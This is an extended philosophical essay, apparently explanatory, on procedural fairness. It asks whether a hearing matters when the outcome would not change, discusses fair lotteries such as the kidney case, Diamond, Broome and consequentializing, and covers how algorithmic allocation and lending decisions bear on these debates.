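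The main dispute is over the fourth premise, which Crummey calls the "narrow instrumental view". The judge Lord Phillips reflected this view in a 2009 case about a man who was not allowed to see the evidence against him on national security grounds, when he asked why disclosure should be essential if it could not affect the result. But the premise is too narrow even for many consequentialists, who also value procedures for the trust they create. In 1924, an English court quashed a conviction for dangerous driving because the magistrates' clerk belonged to a law firm that was acting against the defendant in another case. The magistrates had not consulted the clerk, but the court held that people must be able to see that justice is done.

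The fifth premise doesn't quite match the rule, because it concerns correct outcomes, while the Act concerns outcomes that a fair process would not have changed. Judges reviewing the closure of a centre are not allowed to decide whether closing it was right. An unchanged decision can also be a bad one, since an official too stubborn to listen would make the same bad decision however many hearings were held. A defender of the rule can instead argue that fair procedures matter because they improve decisions, so nobody loses anything when a fair procedure would have led to the same decision.

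This argument is stronger for a single case than for a general rule. If authorities expect courts to excuse them, they have less reason to consult people in the cases where consultation would matter. In a 2015 case, Mr Justice Blake worried that an authority could put people off suing simply by declaring that obeying the law would have made no difference. Someone who cares only about outcomes can therefore oppose section 31(2A), but will find it harder to explain why a person has a complaint when a hearing really would have been pointless.

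### A defendant whose guilt is obvious

Crummey argues that the person does have a complaint, using the example of John, an illiterate prisoner. The parole board denies John an oral hearing and makes him apply in writing, but then releases him. Crummey thinks the board has wronged John, and would also have wronged him if it had released him on the toss of a coin. But someone who cares only about outcomes can agree, because the board needlessly risked keeping John in prison, and it is wrong to expose someone to a needless risk even if they are lucky. So the example doesn't show that a fair procedure has value apart from reducing the risk of a bad result.

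The philosopher Denise Meyerson, whose work Morin-Martel discusses on the Blog of the APA, points to defendants whose guilt is so clear that taking part in the trial could not plausibly affect the verdict. Suppose several cameras film a man robbing a shop, and the police arrest him at the till. The judge watches the film and convicts him without letting him or his lawyer speak. A real defendant might have something useful to say, for example that someone had threatened him or that he deserved a lighter sentence. Suppose this man does not, and a full trial would have ended in the same verdict and sentence. It still seems wrong to convict him without hearing him.

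A court could avoid the problem by counting the trial as part of the outcome. The High Court did this in 2019, when it quashed the conviction of a man whose agent had stood trial in his name. It held that the outcome of a criminal case includes both the trial process and the verdict. On that definition, an unfair trial always makes a difference to the outcome. But the definition doesn't explain why the process should matter to someone who would have been convicted anyway.

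Instrumentalists can give the two replies that Morin-Martel describes. The first is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which hearings will be pointless. The Bromley case supports this reply, because even with hindsight, and with evidence and lawyers on both sides, judges disagreed about whether consultation could have mattered.

This is a good reason to hear the robber, but it has little to do with him. A rule that everyone gets a hearing protects innocent people who look guilty, and he benefits because the court can't tell him apart from them beforehand. If he complains later, when nobody doubts his guilt, the judge can admit to breaking a useful rule without admitting to wronging him.

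The second reply is that our intuitions about the robber come from ordinary cases, where a missing hearing often leads to a mistake, so we stay uneasy even when told to assume there is no mistake. This is plausible, since it is hard to believe such an assumption completely. But in ordinary cases, people denied a hearing usually suffer a slight as well as a risk of error, and our intuitions could have developed in response to either. The intuition alone therefore can't settle whether procedures matter beyond producing correct verdicts, and, as Morin-Martel argues, non-instrumentalists need to give a convincing reason why they do.

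### Respect for people who can answer for themselves

One reason to give a defendant a hearing, even when the result would be the same without it, is that a hearing treats the defendant as a person. The constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe wrote that to be a person, and not a thing, is "at least to be consulted about what is done with one". The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron contrasts people with rabid animals and dilapidated houses, which an official can deal with just by finding out the facts and choosing what to do. A person can understand a rule and may have a view about how it applies to them, and Waldron argues that law respects people by paying attention to that view.

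On this account, the judge took away the robber's chance to answer for himself. The robber might have admitted the crime, tried to explain it, apologised or argued that the law was unjust. Nobody else can do these things for him. His claim to a hearing doesn't depend on whether he is innocent or persuasive, because guilty people can also answer for what they do. It is a claim to an opportunity, so he can give it up by pleading guilty.

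Ronald Dworkin, who valued trials as protection against unjust results, thought Tribe's description of the harm was too vague to be useful. If respect means taking someone seriously, a judge who studies the film with great care has arguably shown it. It isn't obvious why respect should also require a hearing, or how long the hearing should be. Inviting the robber to speak may also be a charade if nothing he says can change the verdict, and that could be more insulting than not asking him at all.

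Waldron's version answers part of this objection. If respect means attending to a person's own view of how a rule applies, the court must at least tell the man what the charge is, let him respond and consider his response. This leaves open how elaborate the procedure should be, which may reasonably depend on what is at stake. The worry about a charade rests on confusing being open to persuasion with being likely to be persuaded. A judge can expect to hear no good reason to acquit and still listen in good faith, ready to acquit if the man gives one. If the judge would ignore even a good reason, the hearing is a charade. The respect account therefore requires a decision-maker who responds to reasons, which holding a hearing doesn't guarantee.

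### Participation and the authority to decide

A decision can be disrespectful and still be binding. Some theorists make the stronger claim that an authority that excludes people from its decisions has no right to impose those decisions on them. Lawrence Solum's "Procedural Justice", for example, treats participation as a condition of legitimate authority.

Crummey develops a similar view from the work of the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Fuller contrasted law with "managerial direction", in which authority runs only from the person giving orders to the person receiving them. Under law, officials also have duties to the people they govern. For example, they must publish the rules, because nobody can choose to follow a rule they don't know about. Evan Fox-Decent, another legal theorist, compares the state to a trustee, who holds power on behalf of others. Citizens accept the state's power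 on condition that it respects the rule of law, which includes fair procedures. An official who skips a required hearing breaks this condition, and so has less authority to make the decision, even if nobody is worse off.

If so, the court's authority to punish the robber is defective until it hears him. Since authority can come in degrees, the natural remedy is a proper trial rather than his release. Similarly, the Court of Appeal required Bromley to consult the users before closing its centre, but did not forbid the closure. Crummey also claims only that an unfair procedure is unjust *pro tanto*, meaning that its unfairness always counts against it, but other considerations may outweigh that. A state might sometimes be justified in letting a flawed decision stand because repeating the procedure would cost too much, though it would still be tolerating an injustice.

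The account is less able to explain who is entitled to take part. Crummey describes people as participants in a process of self-government, which fits citizens well. But Hippolyte was asking for permission to settle in the country, and a tourist arrested on her first day had no part in making its laws. Courts still should not convict the tourist without a hearing. A defender could reply that states owe a hearing to everyone they coerce, citizen or not. That is sensible, but it bases the right to a hearing on respect for the person rather than on self-government.

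Defenders of participation must also avoid justifying it merely as useful. Trevor Allan, whom Crummey quotes, writes that fair procedures help people identify with a decision and accept the result more easily, but a consequentialist could say the same. The argument differs from a consequentialist one only if the robber is entitled to take part even when doing so would not reconcile him to his conviction.

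### What procedures communicate

Crummey's second argument against the narrow instrumental view is about the message that procedures send. It draws on lectures by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who argues that some attitudes have to be shown as well as held. If you wrong a friend, for example, you should tell her you are sorry as well as feel it. Shiffrin thinks that members of a political community owe it to each other to show that they regard one another as equals. Individuals can't reliably do this for millions of strangers, especially since everyone favours those closest to them. Speeches by political leaders aren't enough either, because words need matching conduct. Through law, a community can publicly declare a commitment and then act on it.

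Crummey adds that law can do this only if officials follow fair procedures. He compares the case to a careless driver who hits your car and posts you a cheque for the damage. The sum may be right, but without an explanation or apology you can't tell whether the driver understands why they owe it. Similarly, a parole board that refuses to hold a hearing wrongs prisoners who would have lost as well as those who would have won, because it denies them all the recognition of equal standing that the law promises. For Crummey, section 31(2A) makes matters worse because through it the state tells people that it won't enforce its own procedural rules.

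Convicting the robber without a hearing would suggest that people lose their equal standing once officials are sure about them. Crummey accepts that, on this account, procedures are valuable as a means, though not as a means of reaching correct outcomes. The account can still be non-consequentialist if the state has a duty to show people that they are equals, and not merely a goal of spreading that message as widely as possible.

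One objection is that a message depends on its audience. If the court convicts the robber in secret, nobody receives the message, while a convincing sham trial would send the right message. People might also read section 31(2A) as a sign of thrift rather than contempt, and Crummey offers no evidence of how they actually read it. Shiffrin's account can answer the objection about sham and secret trials, because in both the state's conduct contradicts what it publicly declares. But this answer relies more on how the state treats people than on how they interpret that treatment, which brings the account closer to the one based on respect.

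There may also be less disruptive ways to send the message. A court could formally declare that Bromley had wronged the centre's users and still let the closure go ahead. Section 31(2A) rules this out too, because a declaration is among the remedies the court must refuse. Judges can record the breach in their reasons, as they did in the national park case, but the claim still fails. Avoiding pointless repeat consultations may justify refusing to quash a decision, but it doesn't explain why a court should be unable to grant a declaration.

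Crummey also gives the example of a tennis player who loses badly to Roger Federer and then learns that Federer's coaches had bribed the umpire. Both players have reason to complain, although Federer would have won anyway. The analogy is imperfect because a tennis match has no correct winner independent of how it is played, which makes it resemble Rawls's pure procedural justice. People who go to court, by contrast, usually believe they were entitled to win from the start.

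Crummey replies with the case of a man who receives planning permission and then learns that a stranger bribed the council on his behalf. He may feel his victory is hollow even if he was entitled to the permission. Crummey suggests that his right may not have been fully enforced, because it was a right to the correct decision reached in the right way. But bribery is a serious wrong in itself, and the man may be uncomfortable about the corruption. The robber's case is a better test because the missing hearing is the only thing wrong in it.

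### Procedures and self-respect

Meyerson's relational theory, which draws on research led by the psychologist Tom Tyler, concerns how procedures affect people's sense of their own worth. In Morin-Martel's summary, defendants who thought the procedure unfair found it harder to respect themselves, whether or not they won. Relational theorists think this is because defendants see a criminal case as their society's judgement of them, and take an unfair procedure as a sign that they don't fully belong. Meyerson adds the moral premise, in the spirit of Rawls, that a liberal society should support the conditions for self-respect because people need it to carry out their plans, whatever those plans are.

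On this theory, the robber's self-respect can be hurt in two distinct ways. When the court convicts him, it tells him that he has done something wrong, and he has no complaint about that. But its refusal to hear him also suggests that he doesn't count as a member of society whose answer matters. A fair trial would convict him without suggesting that.

People react differently to the same treatment, which is a problem for the theory that an unfair process harms people by damaging their self-respect. A career criminal who despises the courts may lose no self-respect when a judge ignores him, so the theory seems to imply that the judge has done him no harm. The best reply is that society owes people the conditions for self-respect, though it can't guarantee the feeling. A court should offer the same hearing to defendants who don't care about its opinion, just as a school should be open to children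 who don't want to learn.

This reply makes the theory less dependent on each defendant's psychology, but its defenders still have to explain why actual fairness matters and not only the appearance of it. A consequentialist could also adopt most of the theory by counting lost self-respect as a bad effect. The theory is non-consequentialist only if each person has a claim to the conditions for self-respect, and gains to others don't by themselves override that claim.

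### When a machine decides

These accounts were developed mainly with judges and officials in mind, who can choose to listen. Many banks and public agencies now rely on software to make predictions, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. Whether the same complaints apply depends partly on who uses the software.

The participation and communicative accounts are about states and their laws. They apply directly to a government office that uses software to allocate welfare benefits, but less directly to a bank, which doesn't claim to govern on its customers' behalf. The relational theory could apply wherever people take a decision as a judgment of their standing. Morin-Martel notes that, on this theory, defendants' distrust of AI would be a reason against using it in court, even if it made verdicts more accurate without making the procedure less fair.

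The respect account extends most easily to private companies, since a bank can also treat an applicant as a thing. But it doesn't clearly forbid automation. A human clerk who applies a fixed scoring table pays no more attention to the applicant's view than software does, so the man whom the bank correctly refused without a hearing has much the same complaint in either case. If software makes the first decision, and the applicant can then put his case to someone who can change it, the process as a whole may be respectful.

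In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) ask what procedural justice requires of people who rely on algorithms. They start from the widely accepted principle that a fair procedure treats like cases alike, and apply it to private lenders as well as governments. Suppose a US mortgage company has software that accurately predicts who will default. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her career because she couldn't find affordable childcare. Two others are a couple in a district that lenders historically avoided because of residents' race, and where schools are still underfunded. A fourth applicant has the same credit risk as the other three but has faced no such disadvantage. The software treats all four alike.

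Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that these applicants are not alike in the way that matters, because injustice helps to explain the risk in three of the cases. The software does not account for this because injustice affects both the information it uses, such as postcodes, and the risk it predicts. Its predictions can remain accurate as long as the injustice lasts. Removing race from the data doesn't solve the problem, since other information can stand in for race. Staff would also find it harder to see how much race affects the results.

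A loan officer who accepts the software's rating without question commits what Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach call "doxastic negligence", or negligence in forming a belief. In their definition, a person is negligent in this way if they decide what treatment someone deserves purely on the basis of an algorithm's output. Even if her belief is morally right, the officer is at fault for not considering whether the model leaves out something important, whether it treats like cases alike and whether she needs more information.

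They want the officer to consider options that the software may not offer, such as a different interest rate, and to ask how badly a refusal would affect this applicant and whether she herself is biased. If she is reasonably sure that injustice has put one applicant in a relevantly different position from another, she should offer that applicant better terms. If she is unsure, she should give the applicant the benefit of the doubt while she finds out more.

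This could make lending very slow, because injustice affects so many decisions, and delay can hurt the people the officer is trying to protect. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reply that massive injustice is much worse than inefficiency, and that officers can act while suspending judgement. For example, a lender could approve more applicants from disadvantaged groups, or make its refusals easy to revise. But the disadvantaged applicants in the example really are likely to default, and a loan they can't repay could leave them worse off. Cheaper credit or other financial help may be safer than approving more loans on the usual terms.

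An instrumentalist could accept much of this, because relying blindly on software risks entrenching injustice. The negligent officer resembles a careless driver who happens not to hit anyone. The duty to question the software also differs from the duty to hear people, since an officer could think carefully about the model without contacting the applicant. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach say that something is lost when people can't scrutinise the reasons for a decision, even a just one, but an officer's private caution doesn't give the applicant that opportunity. Hearing the applicant isn't enough either, because he probably can't identify a fault in software he has never seen. So even if the refusal was correct, he may have separate complaints that nobody listened to him and that nobody questioned the software.

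Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach also argue that only humans can deliberate in the way fairness requires. Their argument concerns systems that make predictions from a set of data about each applicant. It applies less easily to software that can read an applicant's objection, ask questions and change the decision. If respect requires only that the bank respond to applicants' reasons, the bank might delegate the listening to such software, as it now does to staff. But the applicant needs a human listener, however well the software responds, if respect requires one person to recognise another.

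## Can the fairness of a process be counted as one of its consequences?

Convicting the shop robber without a hearing seems wrong even though a full trial would have ended in the same verdict and sentence. A consequentialist can agree by counting the lack of a hearing itself as a bad consequence. Whether this works depends on what may count as a consequence. Economists and philosophers have debated that question since the 1960s, using a case much simpler than a trial.

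### One kidney and two patients

A hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it, Ann and Bob. They are equally ill, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Suppose getting the kidney has a utility of 1 and going without has a utility of 0. If the hospital tosses a coin, each patient has an expected utility of ½, which is the utility of getting the kidney multiplied by the chance of getting it.

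| | Ann | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the kidney to Ann | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Give the kidney to Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The total is always 1, so someone who cares only about the total has no reason to toss the coin. Many people still think a toss would be fairer than giving Ann the kidney without one.

A consequentialist can easily explain part of a lottery's appeal. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped force some passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial thought the victims should have been chosen by lot. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, quote his reasoning that a lottery puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against "partiality and oppression". Guarding against partiality is an ordinary benefit, since sailors who are free to choose may spare their friends. But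 if the coin toss still seems fairer when everyone knows that Ann and Bob's surgeon has no favourites, protection against bias can't be the whole explanation.

### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

The coin toss is a problem for a famous argument for utilitarianism. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, argued that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. His theorem assumes that society should be indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. It also assumes that individuals and society both rank risky options according to expected utility theory, which includes the independence axiom. Let p, q and r be any lotteries and α any probability above 0. Then:

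p is at least as good as q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r is at least as good as αq + (1 − α)r

Here αp + (1 − α)r is a lottery that yields p with probability α and r otherwise. The idea is that both mixtures offer the same chance of r, so only the difference between p and q should matter.

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that this leaves no room for the value of a fair chance. Applied to the kidney, his objection runs as follows:

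1. Ann and Bob have equal claims, so giving the kidney to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob.
2. Mix each of these options with a half chance of giving the kidney to Ann. By the independence axiom, the two mixtures are equally good.
3. The mixture of Ann with Ann simply gives her the kidney. The mixture of Bob with Ann is the coin toss.
4. So the coin toss is no better than giving the kidney to Ann.
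5. But the coin toss is better, because it gives Bob a fair chance. Society's preferences should therefore not obey the axiom.

The objection affects more than utilitarianism. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, show that preferring the toss also violates State Dominance, the condition that one option is at least as good overall as another if its outcome is at least as good however the world turns out. If the coin lands heads, Ann gets the kidney whether or not the hospital relies on the coin. If it lands tails, the coin gives the kidney to Bob, which is as good as giving it to Ann, so the toss can't be better than simply giving Ann the kidney. Any theory that values each final distribution without regard to its chances, and then combines those values, faces the same difficulty, even if it gives equality great weight.

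Epstein and Segal respond by dropping the independence axiom for society but keeping it for individuals. They assume instead that when society is indifferent between two options but individuals disagree about them, an even lottery between the two is strictly better than either. Under some further conditions, they prove that social welfare must be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. For two people, a simple example is the product of their expected utilities. Suppose each patient's utility is 2 with the kidney and 1 without. Giving the kidney to Ann then scores 2 × 1 = 2, and the toss scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

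### Why not toss again?

Suppose Ann wins the coin toss. Her getting the kidney is still no better than Bob's getting it, and a toss is supposed to be better than either. So the hospital would seem to have a reason to toss again, and to keep tossing forever.

Epstein and Segal reply that the first toss changes what is fair. Ann and Bob had equal claims to the kidney before the toss, but they no longer do, because Bob has had his chance. The hospital must therefore take into account a chance that no longer exists, but someone who looks only at what can still happen would ignore it.

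Another of their examples shows what goes wrong if a planner ignores the past. Ann and Bob both need an indivisible treatment worth 10, and the planner also has two units of money to share between them. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and two units are worth 3. The planner multiplies utilities, as above. The best plan is to toss for the treatment and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects 5 + 2 = 7, for a score of 49. If Ann wins the treatment, keeping to the plan scores 12 × 2 = 24, but giving Bob all the money scores 10 × 3 = 30. A planner who calculates afresh will therefore break the plan. If both people foresee that the loser will always get all the money, each expects only 6.5, rather than the 7 they would expect if the planner kept to the plan.

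Harsanyi rejected the idea that lotteries make an allocation fairer. He added that even if chance did matter, people have already had it through "the great biological lottery produced by nature", and asked why an official lottery should be fairer. For example, Ann may have been as likely as Bob to be born with the healthier kidneys. Epstein and Segal accept that a natural lottery can replace an artificial one, so their theory doesn't require another lottery if nature has already given everyone a fair chance.

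But an accident does not always give people a fair chance. Suppose the hospital gives the kidney to Ann rather than Bob because her name comes first in the alphabet. Nobody chose her name with kidneys in mind, so in a sense she was lucky. But if every hospital and employer uses the same rule, Ann will beat Bob every time. A separate coin toss for each good would make that unlikely.

### Claims and substitute satisfaction

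Diamond's example brings out the intuition that a toss is fairer, but doesn't explain it. John Broome offered an explanation in his essay "Fairness". For Broome, some reasons why a person should have a good are claims, meaning that the good is owed to that person. Need, desert and merit can all give rise to claims. According to the summary of Broome's theory in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin, 2016), fairness requires that claims be satisfied in proportion to their relative strength. So two people with equal claims to some money should get equal amounts of it.

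Ann and Bob can't share a kidney. The hospital could treat them equally by giving it to neither, and Broome accepts that this would be perfectly fair. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that fairness is achieved if everyone gets the same amount, even "none at all". But throwing the kidney away would be terrible, because it could have saved a life. A lottery puts the kidney to use and gives both patients what Broome calls a surrogate satisfaction of their claims. An equal chance of the kidney is worse than getting it, but better than having one's claim ignored.

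On this view, a claim differs from both a benefit and a right. A utilitarian who has worked out who would benefit most from a kidney has nothing more to say to the person who doesn't get it. A right directly determines what others must do, regardless of who else is in need. A claim is comparative, so how Bob should be treated depends on how Ann is treated. If the hospital simply gives Ann the kidney, Bob can object that his claim was as good as hers but was given no weight. He can't make that objection after losing a fair coin toss, even though he is just as ill.

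Broome extends the argument to unequal claims. If Bob must have an equal chance when his claim is exactly as strong as Ann's, it would be odd for him to have no chance when it is slightly weaker. Fairness therefore calls for a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims have better chances.

In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argued that when we can save either one person or five, tossing a coin is the only fair way to decide. But he also argued that we should save the five without tossing, because the greater good of saving them overrides the unfairness to the one. He claimed that fairness is a consideration separate from the number of lives saved.

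### Describing the outcome more fully

A defender of expected utility theory can accept that the toss is better and still deny that this conflicts with the axioms. Bradley and Stefánsson describe a common reply, which Broome himself has made, that any benefits of the lottery belong in the description of its outcomes. "Bob lacks the kidney after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "Bob lacks the kidney and never had a chance".

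| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss | Bob gets the kidney after a fair toss |
| Give it to Ann | Ann gets the kidney without a toss | Ann gets the kidney without a toss |

If a fair toss adds 0.1 to the value of an outcome, the toss is worth 1.1 however the coin lands, while giving Ann the kidney without a toss is worth 1, so the toss is better by State Dominance. Diamond's argument then fails at the third step, because a mix of "Ann without a toss" and "Bob without a toss" no longer describes what happens when the hospital tosses a coin.

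The economist Amartya Sen provided terms for this move. A culmination outcome is the final result alone, such as Bob not having the kidney. A comprehensive outcome also includes the process that led to it. When a platform removes a woman's video without hearing her, the culmination outcome is that the video is gone, and the comprehensive outcome also includes the fact that nobody heard her.

Including the toss in the description of an outcome creates a technical problem. In the framework that Epstein and Segal take from Harsanyi, society ranks every possible lottery over outcomes, including lotteries that are certain to produce a particular outcome. One of these would always produce "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss that Bob might have won". That is impossible, because if Ann is certain to get the kidney, Bob could not have won it. Anyone who describes outcomes this way must therefore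 either rank impossible options or restrict the theorem to options that could exist. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in the reply, but think it leaves open exactly how to redescribe outcomes and whether anyone can do so without contradiction.

Bradley and Stefánsson prefer to treat chances as goods that people and planners can care about directly. Suppose the kidney is worth 1 to Ann and to Bob, and each values a half chance of it at 0.6. The toss then produces a total of 1.2, so even a planner who only adds up people's prospects will choose it. But if the patients hated uncertainty and valued a half chance at 0.4, the toss would score only 0.8. It would be strange if their dislike of uncertainty determined whether the toss was fair. Bradley and Stefánsson's theory can avoid this result because it also allows a planner to value an equal distribution of chances for its own sake, whatever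 the patients feel about risk.

### Turning duties into rankings

If an outcome can include a coin toss, it can also include a broken promise, a lie or the lack of a hearing. This suggests a general method for turning other moral theories into forms of consequentialism, which philosophers call "consequentializing". In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) takes whatever a non-consequentialist theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right, and makes it relevant to how good the act's outcome is. If outcomes are ranked in a suitable way, exactly the same acts are right under the new theory as under the old one. Portmore argues that this can be done for any plausible non-consequentialist theory.

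Suppose a theory forbids officials to decide a case without a hearing. Its consequentialist counterpart ranks every outcome in which an official skips the hearing below every outcome in which the official holds one. Both theories require a judge to give a robber a hearing, and they differ only in their reasons for requiring it.

Portmore's *Consequentializing* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three reasons for doing this. Some philosophers are drawn to the idea that it is always permissible to bring about the outcome we ought to prefer, but want to avoid utilitarianism's conclusions about, for example, killing innocent people. Others want to show that consequentialism and its rivals differ only in notation, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. A few want to use decision theory to handle choices under uncertainty, which requires numbers for outcomes, and consequentializing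 supplies them.

Suppose an official assigns a value of −10 to deciding a case unfairly and −2 to delaying the decision by a month. She isn't sure whether a claimant received the letter inviting him to a hearing. If there is a 30 per cent chance that he didn't, deciding now has an expected value of −3, so she should wait. If the chance is only 10 per cent, deciding now has an expected value of −1, so she should proceed. Someone who thinks officials have a duty to hear people can use this method without believing that the duty exists because of the numbers.

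Absolute duties are harder to represent. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives the example of an absolute ban on lying, which a consequentializer can restate, roughly, as telling each person to assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. If the official assigns infinite disvalue to her own unfair decisions, going ahead has an expected value of minus infinity whether the chance that the letter went astray is 30 per cent or one in a million. She could then never decide a case while any doubt remained.

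### One unfair hearing to prevent five

A harder test is a case in which treating one person unfairly would prevent more unfairness. Suppose two officials, Clare and Evan, decide appeals about welfare benefits. A corrupt manager tells Clare to decide one appeal without listening to the claimant. If she refuses, the manager will get Evan to decide five other appeals that way. Assume that all six appeals would fail even after a fair hearing, so only the treatment of the claimants is at stake.

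Clare can reduce the number of people treated unfairly by holding one unfair hearing herself, just as the bank could get five applicants heard elsewhere by refusing one man unheard. A consequentialist who counts everyone's unfair hearings equally will say she should hold it, and many non-consequentialists will say she must not.

Clare's consequentialist adviser could try giving her one unfair hearing a worse score than Evan's five. But the rule that binds Clare should also bind Evan if their positions are reversed. No single ranking can then give the right answer in both cases:

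1. To forbid Clare from acting, the ranking must make one unfair hearing by Clare worse than five by Evan.
2. Five by Evan are worse than one by Evan.
3. To forbid Evan from acting when the positions are reversed, the ranking must make one by Evan worse than five by Clare.
4. Five by Clare are worse than one by Clare.
5. It follows that one unfair hearing by Clare is worse than one unfair hearing by Clare, which is impossible.

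The adviser might also count the official's motive, ranking an unfair hearing held to prevent others as worse than five ordinary ones. Everyone could share this ranking, and under it Clare should refuse. But if Evan's five unfair hearings would also be attempts to prevent others, the same ranking would require Clare to hold one hearing of this especially bad kind to prevent five of them.

The usual solution is to make the ranking of outcomes relative to the agent, the person acting. Clare ranks an outcome in which she treats someone unfairly below one in which Evan treats five people unfairly, and Evan likewise ranks his own unfair hearings lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe, who could prevent two other people from breaking their promises by breaking one of his own. Abe should prefer to keep his promise because he has a special responsibility for it, but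 a bystander has no such reason and may prefer that he break it.

It follows that people can properly hope for different things. An inspector who can't intervene may hope that Clare gives in, since five people will then get a fair hearing and only one won't. The inspector can still think Clare would be acting wrongly. This is odd, but many non-consequentialists believe it too, so it isn't a fault of the restated theory in particular.

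Ranking outcomes relative to the agent is still not enough if Clare can prevent five unfair hearings of her own. Suppose that rushing one claimant through today without listening would clear her diary and so prevent her from rushing five next week. If outcomes are ranked only by how few unfair hearings she conducts, she should rush today's claimant. If it is wrong to treat that claimant unfairly even for this purpose, the ranking must also depend on when she acts.

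Critics object that this gives the wrong reason for refusing. The claimant doesn't want a hearing so that Clare can have a clean record. Portmore's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar objection by Christopher Howard. Howard argues that the reason not to kill one person to save five lies in the value of the victim, while agent-relative consequentialism appeals to a self-indulgent preference for clean hands. The entry replies that the victim's value can explain why the agent ought to have that preference. On this view, Clare owes the claimant respect, so she ought to prefer not to treat him unfairly, and this preference makes the unfair hearing wrong. The reply is consistent, but the appeal to her preference seems unnecessary, since respect for the claimant already looks like a sufficient reason to listen to him.

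### Is a theory that fits everything empty?

If a consequentialist can match every moral view by changing the ranking of outcomes, no example can count against consequentialism. The claim that we should do what has the best consequences would then mean little more than that we should do what we should do.

*Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) replies that consequentialism can't match some moral views. Brown makes consequentializing as easy as possible by letting "the good" mean whatever ought to be maximised. Even then, consequentialism requires exactly one ranking of possible worlds to pick out all and only the right acts. Brown proves that a moral theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions.

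Under **agent neutrality**, the outcomes it is right to choose from a given set can't depend on who is choosing. The rule against Clare's unfair hearing breaks this condition because, under that rule, she and Evan should choose differently between the same two outcomes.

**No moral dilemmas.** In every situation, at least one available act must be right. Suppose an official has an absolute duty to hear each of two people today but has time for only one. Whatever the official does is then wrong. No ranking of a finite set of options can produce this result, because at least one option always ranks at least as high as every other.

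The dominance condition says that if one option is right and another is wrong when both are available, the wrong one can't become right in another situation where the first is still available. Views about what is good enough often break this condition. Suppose a procedure is acceptable if it is at least 80 per cent as accurate as the best one available. Decisions on paper score 75, short interviews score 90 and full trials score 100. When trials are available, the minimum is 80, so interviews are acceptable and decisions on paper are not. If trials become unavailable, the minimum falls to 72 and decisions on paper become acceptable, even though the agency could still hold interviews.

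The last two conditions matter for procedural fairness because many people think that a fair hearing is an adequate one, and that adequacy depends on what the institution can afford. On Brown's definition, this view can't be consequentialist.

The first condition is more controversial. Brown considers an obvious way around it, which is to say that Clare and Evan share the aim of not being the one who treats people unfairly, as two runners share the aim of winning the race. Brown objects that a shared ranking of this kind would also have to compare Clare's position in one world with Evan's in another. Nobody ever has to choose between those, so the ranking could place them in either order without changing what anyone should do. Many rankings would then fit the theory equally well, and none of them could be called the good. *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View* reaches the opposite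 conclusion, arguing that moral theories in general assess states of affairs from a first-person point of view when they forbid acts like Clare's, and that an agent-neutral consequentialism can do the same.

Much of this disagreement is about what to call consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition is broader than Brown's and includes even ethical egoism, the view that people should do what is best for themselves, as a form of act consequentialism. Such a broad definition makes the charge of emptiness harder to answer. The same kind of redescription can also turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory, by declaring that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximises pleasure, but few people would conclude that Bentham's utilitarianism was therefore Kantian.

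The remaining disagreement is about explanation. Consequentialists hold that an act is wrong *because* its consequences are worse, so a restated theory must get this explanation right as well as condemn the same acts. Philosophers such as W. D. Ross argued that the wrongness explains the badness. On this view, a broken promise makes the world worse only because breaking promises is wrong. If the woman's missing hearing makes the world worse only because the platform owed her a hearing, then the duty explains why the consequence is bad. Consequentialists like Portmore answer that reasons for acting depend on reasons for preferring one outcome to another.

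The kidney case suggests that a consequentialist view of fairness can be informative if its defender says in advance how much a fair process is worth. If a fair toss is worth 0.1, the hospital should toss a coin when this loses less than 0.1 of other value, and should give the kidney straight to Ann when it loses more, for example because the delay damages the organ. The view is informative because people can disagree with these conclusions. If its defender instead changes the figure after each case to match what already seemed fair, the figure doesn't explain those judgments.

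### Should software draw lots?

Organisations now use software to decide who gets scarce goods such as job interviews and medical treatment. The software typically scores everyone, and the highest scorers get the good. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, use Broome's theory to argue that this is often unfair, because someone just below the cut-off has almost as strong a claim as someone just above it but gets no chance.

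Jain and colleagues turn Broome's theory into two requirements. People with stronger claims must have better chances, and everyone with some claim must have some chance. Always choosing the people with the highest scores breaks both requirements, while an equal lottery breaks the first by giving strong and weak claims the same chance. They propose a lottery that selects one person at a time. In each round, a person's chance is the strength of their claim divided by the total strength of the claims of everyone still waiting. If two patients need one kidney and their claims have strengths of 0.51 and 0.49, their chances are 51 and 49 per cent.

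The same formula gives a patient with a claim of 0.01 a 1 per cent chance against someone with a claim of 0.99. The philosopher Brad Hooker had objected to Broome that it would be very unfair if a patient who stood to lose a finger won a medicine that another needed to survive. Jain and colleagues therefore allow partial lotteries, in which the strongest claims succeed automatically, the weakest are left out and only those near the cut-off enter the draw. This avoids Hooker's result but leaves some people with genuine claims no chance, which Broome's argument was supposed to rule out.

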